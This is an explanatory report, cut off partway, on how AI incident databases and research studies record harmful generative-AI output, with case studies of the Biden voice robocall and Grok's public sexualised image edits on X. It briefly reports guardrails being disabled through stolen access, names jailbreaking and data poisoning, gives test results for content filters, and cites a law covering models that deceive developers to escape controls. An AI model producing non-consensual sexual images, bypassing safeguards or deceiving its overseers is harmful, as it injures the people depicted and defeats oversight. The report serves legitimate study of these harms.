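# Documented incidents of harmful output from generative AI: who was involved, what was produced and how

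## What counts as an incident, and who keeps the records

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video, usually in response to a written request. It includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, image generators and voice-cloning services. Most of what people make with these tools is harmless. In this report, harmful output means AI-generated content that causes damage when people see, hear, believe or act on it. Examples include nude pictures of real people made without their consent, videos that demean a religious group, audio of a politician saying things they never said, and advice that helps someone injure themselves.

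AI agents, programs that carry out tasks through other software, can also do harm by their actions, such as deleting a company's files or breaking into a computer. This report does not cover those actions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate catalogue of them, with 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. The catalogue leaves out deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered media that show a real person doing or saying something they did not.

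A few public databases record incidents of harmful output from generative AI. They rely mostly on news stories, and their keepers disagree about what to include. No public authority collects reports worldwide.

### Harm, near harm and hazard

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The main disagreement is over whether harm must have occurred. Wei and Heim include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

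The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, keeps the two apart. Under the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

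- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. Harmful content mostly qualifies as an incident under the clauses on rights and communities, because a fake nude, for example, doesn't physically injure anyone or disrupt infrastructure.

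Editors at the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive that opened in November 2020, define an incident more widely, as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played a part. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) states that the editors record public allegations and do not rule on whether each is true. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system stopped the damage, such as a bank clerk who steps in as a customer is about to send money to a scammer using a cloned voice. It usually does not count if the system's own safeguard catches the problem.

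Anything short of this is recorded separately as an "issue", meaning harm that has not yet occurred or has not yet been detected. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) says the category was needed because of a backlog in the review queue, where people kept submitting material about risks although an incident had to involve an actual event.

An offensive output is not an incident on its own, so the records deliberately leave out a great deal of offensive material. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a false or offensive chatbot reply needs something more, such as a person who relied on it or suffered psychological injury. A video that someone circulates to mislead voters is an incident, while a deceptive image that researchers make in a laboratory demonstration is classed as an issue. Political memes and attack images do not qualify merely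 because they are misleading or offensive.

### How a news story becomes a record

An entry in the AI Incident Database starts when someone fills in a form. Most people submit a news article, though some submit court filings, academic papers or social media posts. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of these people pass on articles they have read about incidents rather than searching for incidents themselves.

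An editor then stores the article as a "report", with its original title, author, date and full text, and checks whether it describes a specific event, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and whether there was real harm or a credible near miss. The editor also searches the existing records. If the event already has an entry, the editor adds the article to it, and later lawsuits and official findings about the event go there too. If the event is new, the editor opens an incident with its own number and writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters. The entry also lists who developed the system, who deployed it, who suffered harm, and which systems played a part. "Deployer" means anyone who deliberately used the system in the event, including attackers. If an event involves the same system as an earlier incident and has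 similar causes and harms, editors can file it as a "variant" of that incident.

Ten articles about one deepfake therefore count as one incident, but one incident can include many harms. Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that some entries cover a single event, while others follow a journalist's story that combines several.

Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database in 2026. The database has grown since, and its *Generative AI systems* page listed an Incident 1867 in early December. Incident numbers run higher than the actual count, so 1,867 is not the total.

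Staff at the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also curate entries by hand, and they accept suggestions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the repository's definition of an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and that amounts to some kind of breakdown, loss or crisis, resulting in actual or potential harm. The definition is unusual in stating that the event must become public, a condition that every database of this type has in practice. Curators label each entry by sector, technology, purpose and effect. The repository holds more than 2,200 incidents, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026). As the repository's name implies, some of them concern plain algorithms and automation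 rather than generative AI.

The OECD's monitor runs almost without people. Its pipeline works like this:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor takes the events that carry AI-related tags, roughly 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, working from a summary.
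3. The models then judge each article in the event from its text, and the most common label wins. An event that began as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles read as hazards.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in the type of harm, severity, country and affected groups, using three articles from different outlets.
5. Software finds the ten stored summaries closest to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new record.

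The monitor can split one case into several events because it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD concedes that later articles are likely to become a separate event, and news of a case often comes out over months or years, as an arrest and then a trial follow. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and got 77 full matches. After removing duplicates and general trend stories, they were left with three individual cases.

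That is a reason for caution in interpreting the monitor's size. According to the same paper, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database. The OECD showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined by 10 November 2026 and about 19,660 by 5 December. This is about 29 new records a day, close to the average of 30 that the methodology page gives in one place, though it gives ten in another.

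The MIT AI Incident Tracker, another well-known resource, takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. Its makers relabel those records using two classification schemes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the tracker's tally for March 2026 as 1,366 distinct incidents with 5,499 reports.

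### Three families of labels

Coders can use a scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, to work out what was harmed and how. The scheme has four requirements: someone or something that suffered harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Coders then record whether the harm is tangible, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, or intangible, and whether it has occurred or may yet occur. The work is slow. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently before a peer review. CSET has classified a little over 200 incidents this way.

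The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme (GMF) is for people who want a technical post-mortem. Coders record the system's purpose (recognising faces, say), the technology it used, and the technical fault that caused the bad result, such as training data that did not resemble the real world. They mark each label as "known" or only "potential", a useful distinction because news stories rarely explain how a model works.

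MIT's causal scheme covers whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. A companion scheme sorts by subject into seven domains of risk and 24 subdomains.

A database can host all of these schemes at once, as the AI Incident Database does, but Sidhu and colleagues write that "in practice none has been applied across the full database." Krawczyk and colleagues, as users of the database, observed that editors fill in the basic fields for nearly every incident, while the classification labels are optional and incomplete. Readers therefore cannot look up what share of incidents involved deliberate abuse, which is why two research teams classified incidents by hand.

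### The Biden robocall as a test

A single case shows how the schemes behave. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democratic voters in the state received automated calls in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The voice urged them not to vote on Tuesday and claimed that their votes would matter more in November. By Monday the state's attorney general was investigating, as Swenson and Weissert (2024), in *What a bunch of malarkey*, reported. (The headline is a favourite phrase of Biden's, which the call imitated.)

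The AI Incident Database's *Incident 628* names the people investigators later found were involved. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, hired Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, to make the voice. Life Corporation sent the calls. The caller ID falsely pointed to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Phillips distanced himself from the affair. Kramer admitted commissioning the call, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in June 2025.

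The MIT labels in the table come from the database's own entry, where a machine assigned them. The CSET and GMF rows apply those schemes' definitions to the facts above.

| Scheme | What the coder must settle | A reasonable coding |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | What harm occurred, and to whom | Intangible harm that occurred: deception of voters about their vote, a violation of rights |
| GMF | Goal, method, technical failure | Goal: imitate a voice. Method: speech synthesis. Failure: none known |
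| MIT causal | Cause, intent, timing | Human, intentional, post-deployment |
| MIT domain | Area of risk | Malicious actors and misuse; disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale |

The causal row is easy, and two careful coders would almost certainly agree on it. The others leave room for argument.

CSET asks whether harm occurred. In the case of the New Hampshire call, it seems to have, because a lie about someone's vote wrongs that person as soon as it reaches them, whatever they do next. The OECD's software also classified the case as an incident, with harm to the public interest and to human or fundamental rights. A strict coder might say the harm was only potential, because no one has pointed to a voter who stayed at home. New Hampshire's secretary of state said on primary day that the call was unlikely to affect the results.

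Sullivan is harder to classify. The AI Incident Database lists her among those harmed, and callers did bother her family. But she became involved through a false caller ID, an old telephone trick that needs no AI. CSET's scheme requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm, so a careful coder could leave her out.

GMF is the worst fit for the Biden robocall because nothing failed. Somebody wanted a copy of Biden's voice and the software made one. One coder would leave the failure field empty, while another would enter a "potential" failure, reasoning that the tool should have checked whether the speaker had consented. The problem extends well beyond this robocall, because a scheme built around malfunction can record little about a system that does exactly what a malicious user wants.

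It is unclear whether calls to one party's voters in one small state count as "at scale" under MIT's subject scheme. They might fit just as well in the neighbouring subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

The entry's description names Kramer and Carpenter, but its developer and deployer fields both read "Unknown". Under the current guide, a person who deliberately used the system is a deployer, and editors are supposed to remove "Unknown" tags, so this looks like an old entry that nobody has updated. A researcher who used the deployer field to count political consultants would miss this case. The entry's 15 reports also include a 2025 article about an FBI warning that concerns different impersonators.

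The OECD has at least two records of the robocalls. *AI-Generated Biden Deepfake Robocalls Used to Suppress Voter Turnout* (2024) dates from February, after Carpenter's role became public. *AI-Generated Biden Robocalls Lead to Voter Suppression Charges* (2024) dates from June, after the indictment. Counting each record as a separate incident would therefore count the same set of calls at least twice.

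### Evidence from outside the databases

State investigators, the Federal Communications Commission and a telephone-industry group that traces calls worked out who was behind the robocall, and Carpenter told his story to NBC News. In this case, as in most well-documented ones, the facts came from outside the databases, so the databases are better for finding a case than for establishing what happened in it.

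Court files usually give the most detail on how someone made an output. They can contain chat logs, payment records and the contents of a seized computer. But they exist only for people who were caught or sued, and a complaint or indictment gives only one side's version. Companies that run AI services can see the requests themselves and the accounts behind them, which courts have to ask for. Their threat reports describe abuse that would otherwise go unseen, though each company chooses what to publish and knows little about what people do with other firms' tools.

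Hotlines for child sexual abuse material receive images from the public and from platforms, and their analysts may examine material that most researchers cannot lawfully view. The analysts see the image and where it appeared, but much less often learn who made it. Regulators can demand internal documents, but usually do so after a scandal has started. Researchers who sample posts on a platform can estimate how much of a given kind of content circulates and how many people viewed it, but they can rarely tell from a post alone which tool produced the content.

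Case-by-case records may be the wrong way to track very common harms. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that non-consensual sexual deepfakes, for example, are so widespread that population surveys and platform data would work better.

### What the law obliges anyone to report

Governments have begun to require reports, but the duties cover very little harmful content.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest, requiring providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report them to the EU's AI Office. A serious incident is a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For high-risk systems, the deadline is two days for infrastructure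 cases, ten for a death and 15 for the rest. Near misses do not count. Content harms could count under the fundamental-rights clause or, where someone dies or falls seriously ill, the health clause, but only if the system or model belongs to a regulated class. Nobody has to publish the reports. Golpayegani and colleagues note that parts of the Act were still not in force in July 2026, when a set of amendments took effect.

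California's SB 53 applies to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the limit drops to 24 hours and the report goes to a suitable authority. The law names four types:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's trained parameters that results in death or injury
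- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that raises catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

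An ordinary fake nude, hateful video or cloned voice meets none of the American criteria. If both state laws had been in force in January 2024, no one involved in the robocall incident would have had to report it. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged reports specific to AI incidents.

### Six ways to produce a harmful output

The published schemes include little about how the person got the system to produce the content, which matters a great deal for prevention. The case records in the following sections therefore name this production route, along with the actor, the target, the output, its spread, how it came to light and how firm the attribution is. The list of routes is a working tool for comparing these cases, and no database uses it.

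- **Plain request to a public service.** Someone types a request or uploads a photograph, and the service complies. In 2023, Hoffmann recounts, users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities' voices with the voice generator of the company ElevenLabs.
- **Stolen or resold access.** The user enters through someone else's account or credentials. According to the AI Incident Database, the network known as Storm-2139 allegedly did this with Microsoft's AI service, disabled its guardrails (the filters and trained refusals that block certain content) and sold access to others.
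- **Purpose-built app.** A seller offers a tool for the harmful job itself, such as an app that turns a clothed photograph into a fake nude.
- **Open-weight model run privately.** The user downloads a model's trained parameters and runs it on a private machine, where the developer can neither see the requests nor refuse them.
- **The developer's own instructions.** The fault lies in what the company told the system to do, for example in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before any user writes to it.
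- **Error or drift with no harmful request.** The system invents something false, or slides into harmful replies over a long conversation. One recent entry in the AI Incident Database concerns an Australian patient whose medical notes, drafted by an AI transcription tool, wrongly recorded use of psychedelic mushrooms.

The most similar published scheme is Hoffmann's list of six "mechanisms of harm", drawn from the CSET-coded incidents and then checked against a random set of 200. The intentional mechanisms are harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which results from putting a system into a particular setting. Hoffmann's list is broader because it has to cover weapons and shopping algorithms as well as chatbots, but its "misuse" category is too coarse for generative content. That category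 can include a plain request, a stolen account and a model on someone's home computer, which call for different remedies. A company can refuse the request and close the account, but it can do nothing about a copy of the model that it no longer controls.

Hoffmann also warns that outsiders generally cannot tell which model a harmful product uses, and therefore whether someone built the model for that purpose or misused an existing one. The same problem makes it hard to assign incidents to routes. An undressing app may run an open-weight model behind a payment page, or it may send its customers' pictures to a public service without disclosing it. Some cases need two routes, and others have to be left undecided. The robocall's route cannot be settled from its database entry, which names no voice tool. The most likely route is a plain request to a public voice-cloning service.

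## What two studies found when they classified incidents by hand

Because the databases' own labels are patchy, two research teams read hundreds of incidents and classified each themselves. A group at Carnegie Mellon University worked from database entries, and a group at Google worked from news reports from 2023 and early 2024. Both concluded that most of the reported harm came from people using ordinary tools, without breaking into anything. However, the Google researchers excluded malfunctions from the start, so only the Carnegie Mellon study compares misuse with technical faults.

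### Failures of use and failures of technology

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, merged the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository and kept the 499 incidents in which they judged a generative system to be at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and because it defines an incident more broadly. Two of the authors trained together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. They give no figure for how often they had disagreed. For each incident they recorded:

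- the form of the output (text, image, audio, video or a mixture)
- up to two groups who suffered harm
- up to two harms, from a list of 41
- every "failure mode" that applied, from a list of 14

"Failure mode" is an engineering term for a way something goes wrong. The list includes human conduct as well as technical faults.

In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a set of slides about the study, Li and Bickersteth work through a Colorado case in which a lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, filed a motion citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The coders recorded two failure modes: hallucination, which is false output presented as fact, and improper use, because Crabill should have checked the citations. They also recorded harm to reputation and to civil liberties. The incident harmed both Crabill, who used ChatGPT, and Crabill's client, who did not.

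| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use 198, undisclosed or unwelcome use 80, improper use 23, contested use 7 |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination 56, breach of contextual norms 36, weakness to adversarial prompting 19, failed guardrails 13, poor common sense 2 |
| Design | 112 | Problems with data collection 86, poor training data 25, resource demands 3 |
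| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use 6, lack of openness about a model's limits 3 |

(The numbers add up to more than 499 because one incident can have several failure modes.)

Malicious use appears in 40% of the incidents. Li and colleagues apply the label when someone uses generative AI to harm others, for example through disinformation, fraud, defamation or sexual images made without consent. A milder category, "undisclosed or unwelcome use", covers people who use AI output where others expected human work, such as a publisher that puts AI art on a book cover.

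Adversarial prompting, or wording a request to get around a model's restrictions, appears in only 19 incidents, and failed guardrails appear in 13. Most malicious users apparently didn't need to trick the tool, either because it had no relevant restriction or because the request looked harmless. Both counts are probably too low, since news stories seldom describe what someone typed.

Text was the most common form of output, with 219 incidents, followed by images with 93, video with 76 and audio with 49. The other 62 involved more than one form. Hallucination was common in the text incidents, while malicious use was the leading failure mode for every other form. The most common harm was impersonation or identity theft, with 108 incidents, followed by political manipulation with 95. The coders recorded toxic content 48 times, sexualisation 46 times and stereotyping 12 times. They recorded physical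 harm of any kind in only nine incidents.

Some of the 499 incidents do not concern harmful output. Many of the 86 about data collection are disputes over how companies gathered their training material, such as OpenAI's transcription of more than a million hours of YouTube videos. Without those 86, the share of malicious use would rise from 40% to as much as 48%.

Li and colleagues also looked at which models people had used to make fake nudes. In every case where the tool was known, it ran on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. They suspect that most of the worst applications also use open-source models, but concede that public information rarely shows whether a model was open or closed.

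### People who never used the system

Li and colleagues use the term "interacting stakeholder" for anyone who deliberately deals with a generative system, whether as an individual or organisational user, a developer or a deployer. A "non-interacting stakeholder" is a person, organisation, community or whole society harmed without having chosen to use the system. Examples include a woman shown in a fake nude and a magazine flooded with machine-written stories.

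Most of the incidents harmed those who were not using the system. What the scheme calls autonomy harms, mainly impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness, affected people or organisations other than the user in all but one case. Political and economic harms affected society in all but one case. Damage to reputation was the only category of harm that tended to affect users.

Li and colleagues argue that this matters for accountability because people who choose to benefit from a technology normally take on some of its risks too. Someone who makes a deepfake takes on very little risk, while the person depicted gets nothing from the technology and may have to go to court for a remedy. Developers therefore have little commercial reason to protect the people depicted unless an outside body makes them.

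The finding depends partly on definitions. Malicious use means harm to *others*, so the 198 malicious incidents almost automatically count as harm to non-users, and the result largely reflects how many such incidents the databases hold. The coding rules also make harm to non-users more likely to be recorded. If an incident had more than two harms, the coders kept the two most severe, and they measured severity partly by the size of the group affected, so harm to a single user would tend to be dropped in favor of harm to "society".

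The coders also assumed the worst where facts were missing. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down. Nobody knew whether that was the wrong decision, so the coders assumed it was. Under the same rule, a political fake that fooled nobody could count as harm to society, and the New Hampshire robocall would count in full whatever its effect on turnout. The totals are therefore better understood as counts of harm that could have happened in reported events.

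Both databases record single events, so they also miss harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot or a decline in critical thinking. Li and colleagues note that these harms may fall mainly on users. Their coders recorded addiction once and over-reliance once.

None of this reverses the finding, though the size of the majority is uncertain. Cloned voices and fake nudes account for a large part of the set, and no coding rule would classify them as harm to the person who made them. The published version of the paper also warns that the analysis is "strictly correlative", meaning that it shows which failures and harms occur together but cannot prove that one caused the other.

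### Ten ways to misuse a working tool

"Malicious use" is a very broad label, which Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already divided more finely in *Generative AI Misuse*. They worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; at Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online threats; and at Google.org. They drew 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, which they found through keyword searches and a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites. Its cases are now dated, but the paper's list of tactics is still useful.

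The table lists the ten tactics that exploit what a model can normally do. Each number is how often the researchers linked a tactic to a form of output, and one case can appear several times.

| Tactic | What the person does | Image | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Takes on a real person's identity and acts as them | 4 | 3 | 28 | 21 |
| Sockpuppeting | Creates invented people or accounts online | 17 | 18 | 7 | 6 |
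| Scaling and amplification | Automates or multiplies content | 15 | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| Falsification | Fabricates evidence, such as documents or pictures of events | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Makes sexual material with a real adult's likeness | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Appropriated likeness | Uses or alters a real person's likeness | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Intellectual property infringement | Uses someone's work without permission | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
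| Child sexual abuse material | Makes sexual material showing children | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeting and personalisation | Tailors output to particular victims | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Counterfeit | Imitates a work, brand or style and passes it off as real | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Impersonation is easy to confuse with appropriated likeness, but in impersonation the fake person acts. The researchers cite the Biden robocall as an example because the voice gave voters instructions. An appropriated likeness is static, as when someone altered a photograph of detained Indian wrestlers to make them smile.

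Impersonation accounts for more than half of the audio entries and nearly half of the video ones. Fake personas and mass-produced content more often involve text and still images. A company that offers voice cloning faces a different problem from one that offers a chatbot, so a single safety policy for generative AI is unlikely to suit both.

Marchal and colleagues listed tactics for attacking the AI systems themselves separately. These include jailbreaking, which means getting around a model's restrictions altogether, and poisoning, which means corrupting its training data. Nearly nine in ten of the documented uses exploited ordinary capabilities instead. Researchers testing for weaknesses carried out almost all of the attacks. Outside research, 210 of the 212 tactics that the paper records exploited ordinary capabilities.

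In one of the two exceptions, some artists used a tool that adds invisible changes to their pictures, so that any model trained on them without permission learns badly. The other was FreedomGPT, a chatbot its makers offered without the usual restrictions. Neither was really criminal. Marchal and colleagues caution that jailbreaks may often happen without publicity. Their taxonomy also has no category for stolen accounts, the method the Storm-2139 network allegedly used, so it would not have captured such cases well.

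Many of the tactics, such as forging documents and running fake accounts, are older than generative AI. The researchers argue that the technology made them cheaper and opened them to people with no technical skill. They also found uses that troubled them even though they broke no rule of the service. In February 2024, two activist groups recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to press Congress for action on guns, and it is debatable whether that was misuse.

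### What people wanted, and where the hate went

Marchal and colleagues then asked what each person was trying to achieve. The most common goal was shaping public opinion, at 27%. Profit made up 21%, scams and fraud 18%, research 15%, and harassment 6%. The paper presents the figure for public opinion as a share of cases, but its table counts 249 uses of a tactic, so a case that involved three tactics counts three times. The order of the goals is probably right, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

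The researchers gave each case only one main goal, which they inferred from press reports and call an educated guess. Allowing only one goal per case also splits some kinds of content across several goals. Sexual images of adults appear 11 times under profit, because people sold them, eight times under harassment, twice under fraud and once under public opinion. The list of goals alone therefore does not show how common such images were.

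The researchers recorded hate as the goal in just two of the 249 entries, but they filed other racist or antisemitic material under different goals. They classified the abusive celebrity voices that 4chan users made in 2023 as harassment. They classified fake clips of election candidates abusing minorities as attempts to shape opinion, since the makers wanted to damage the candidates.

Li and colleagues coded harm rather than motive and recorded toxic content in nearly 10% of their incidents. Their category is broader than hate, so this figure is not directly comparable with the other study's figure of under 1%. Still, the gap mostly reflects what each team chose to code. Coding by output or harm is better for a reader who wants to know what people saw and heard.

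The exclusion of accidents is a more serious limit. Marchal and colleagues define misuse as deliberate, so their study leaves out invented facts and biased answers unless someone exploited them. This definition suits a study of abuse, but it also means that researchers employed by a major AI developer produced an account of harm that cannot include developers' own mistakes. In Li's figures, 118 of the 499 incidents involved a failure of development or evaluation, which the definition of misuse leaves out.

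### Why an earlier study found the opposite

*Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez and colleagues, 2024) used language models to classify 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI by what the harm was, where it originated and who suffered it. According to Li and colleagues, the vast majority of those incidents harmed the person dealing directly with the system, and most were not malicious. In their own study, Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed someone else and most were malicious.

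Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology. They argue that a faulty recommendation or scoring system harms the person interacting with it, while a generative system produces output that its user can use against other people. They cite a study of speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues, who also found that most harms fell on people other than the user. This is weak support, because Hutiri's team annotated only 35 incidents and voice generators are among the tools most suited to impersonation.

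The explanation is plausible for malice, because generative tools can make fakes, which people use to deceive. It also fits the trend over time. Reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022, according to TIME, and since 2023 incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. About half of the incidents in MIT's tracker, which covers all types of AI, are now labelled "intentional". An intentional outcome need not be malicious, but the figure suggests that Velázquez's result may not hold for a newer set of incidents, even one that isn't limited to generative AI.

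It is less convincing about who is harmed. Older systems like self-driving cars and face recognition also harm bystanders who never chose to use them, such as a pedestrian hit by a car or someone the police arrest because of a false match. These systems were among the most frequently reported before 2023. If Velázquez's language models classed such people as dealing directly with the system, then the two teams partly disagree about what the words mean. A fair test would have the same coders apply the same definitions to both generative and other incidents, which neither team did.

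Daniele Quercia, one of Velázquez's co-authors, has since helped to build a much larger set. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases and removed duplicates to get 9,001 incidents involving all types of AI between January 2016 and September 2026. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled the incidents. The researchers compared its labels with a human coder's on 100 incidents and got an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That level of agreement makes the model a reasonable substitute for human coders, although the human check covered only about 1% of the set.

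They wanted to see whether companies listed in the United States had warned investors about the kinds of harm that later occurred, so their detailed results cover only the 1,901 incidents they could match to company filings. In 58% of these, the harm arose from what the system could or could not do, and in 25% from people's interaction with it, whereas most of Li's incidents arose from use. The sample may explain this difference, so it doesn't clearly support Li's explanation. Five companies, among them Tesla and Amazon, account for 76% of the matched incidents. OpenAI is absent because it had no such filings, and people who use AI privately don't count as responsible parties. Those rules exclude much of the malicious use that Li's team found.

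Two other large collections from 2026 address narrower questions. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used language models to sort 9,705 database entries by how organisations and others responded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children. Its coders had to add categories for sexual exploitation, compulsive use and over-reliance because schemes designed with adults in mind did not describe those cases adequately. They also counted only one primary failure per incident, whereas Li's team counted every failure that applied. None of these collections repeats Li's analysis of generative AI on a larger scale, so that analysis of 499 incidents remains the best detailed breakdown, although it dates from 2025 and lacks later incidents.

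### Would a filter have caught it?

Better filters might reduce the harm from misuse. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, tested filters on real failures of a different kind. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 conversations in which a chatbot or similar text system had embarrassed or endangered the organisation that deployed it, and for which much of the exact wording was public. They then wrote a corrected version of each.

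The results differ again for this selection, with flaws in the model causing 76% of the failures and intentional abuse only 15%. In a summary, Le Jeune and colleagues report that false or invented information was the most common problem, at 33%, while bias and discrimination made up 8% and violence and toxicity 7%. The study covers only text and counts only harm to the deployer, so malicious deepfakes could not appear.

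The researchers ran ten moderation tools over the 68 harmful conversations and the 68 corrected ones. For comparison they gave the same job to three general-purpose language models. A selection of the results:

| Tool | Harmful conversations caught (of 68) | Corrected conversations wrongly flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
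| LlamaGuard with PromptGuard | 29 | 12 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LangchainEval | 47 | 8 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

The table uses raw counts because the paper's false-positive percentages are wrong. The paper divides a tool's false alarms by all the alarms that tool raised, instead of by the number of safe conversations. LLM Guard's correct rate is 51%, not the reported 40%.

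Every dedicated tool except LangchainEval, which runs on a proprietary language model, either missed at least half of the failures or raised a great many false alarms. But the test was hard for these tools. False statements were the largest group of failures, and a filter that looks for hate, sex and violence cannot detect a politely worded falsehood. When Meta's BlenderBot described a Dutch politician as a terrorist, for example, the sentence contained nothing that such a filter would flag as abusive. The general-purpose models also had an advantage, since the researchers gave them the study's own list of hazards to look for. Any failure that a filter had already stopped would never have become a public incident, so the sample over-represents cases that filters miss.

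All four authors work at Giskard AI, a company that sells testing for AI systems and so benefits if customers believe that off-the-shelf filters are not enough. They published the conversations and the code, which lets others check the work, and they say that 68 examples are too few for a benchmark. The models they tested are also several generations old. The result that seems most likely to hold up is that a capable general model given a clear list of what to look for did much better than a generic filter. This approach helps a company supervise its own chatbot, but it doesn't stop someone from making a fake on a private machine.

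## Grok's image editor on X, December 2025 to January 2026

Around New Year 2026, users of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, asked the Grok chatbot's account to undress or sexualise photographs of other people. Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which also owns X, posted the results in public. This was probably the largest burst of sexual AI images on record, and users did not need a private machine or a trick to get past a filter.

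| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Actor | X users who made the requests; xAI, which built the tool; X, which published the output |
| Target | Mostly women, from celebrities to private individuals; also men and some children |
| Output | Photographs altered to show real people in underwear or swimwear, with clothing removed, or in sexual poses |
| Production route | Plain request to a public service |
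| Spread | Public at once, as replies on X; estimates run from 1.8 million sexualised images of women to 3 million of anyone |
| How it came to light | Complaints from the people shown, then counts by researchers and reporters |
| Attribution | Certain for the tool, because Grok's own account posted the images; partial for the users, whose account names are visible but whose identities often are not; undecided for the companies' legal responsibility |

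### From an edit button to 4.4 million images

On 25 December 2025 Musk invited people on X to try Grok's new image and video editing. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) describes how the image editing worked. A user moved the cursor over any picture on the site, clicked an "Edit Image" icon in the corner, typed the change into a text box and got back an altered copy. The person whose picture it was received no notice and could not refuse. Musk's own demonstration added two children to a photograph of a couple. Users could also request an edit by addressing Grok's account in an ordinary post.

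The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, dates the feature to 29 December, according to The Independent. Musk's post shows that the feature existed at least four days earlier.

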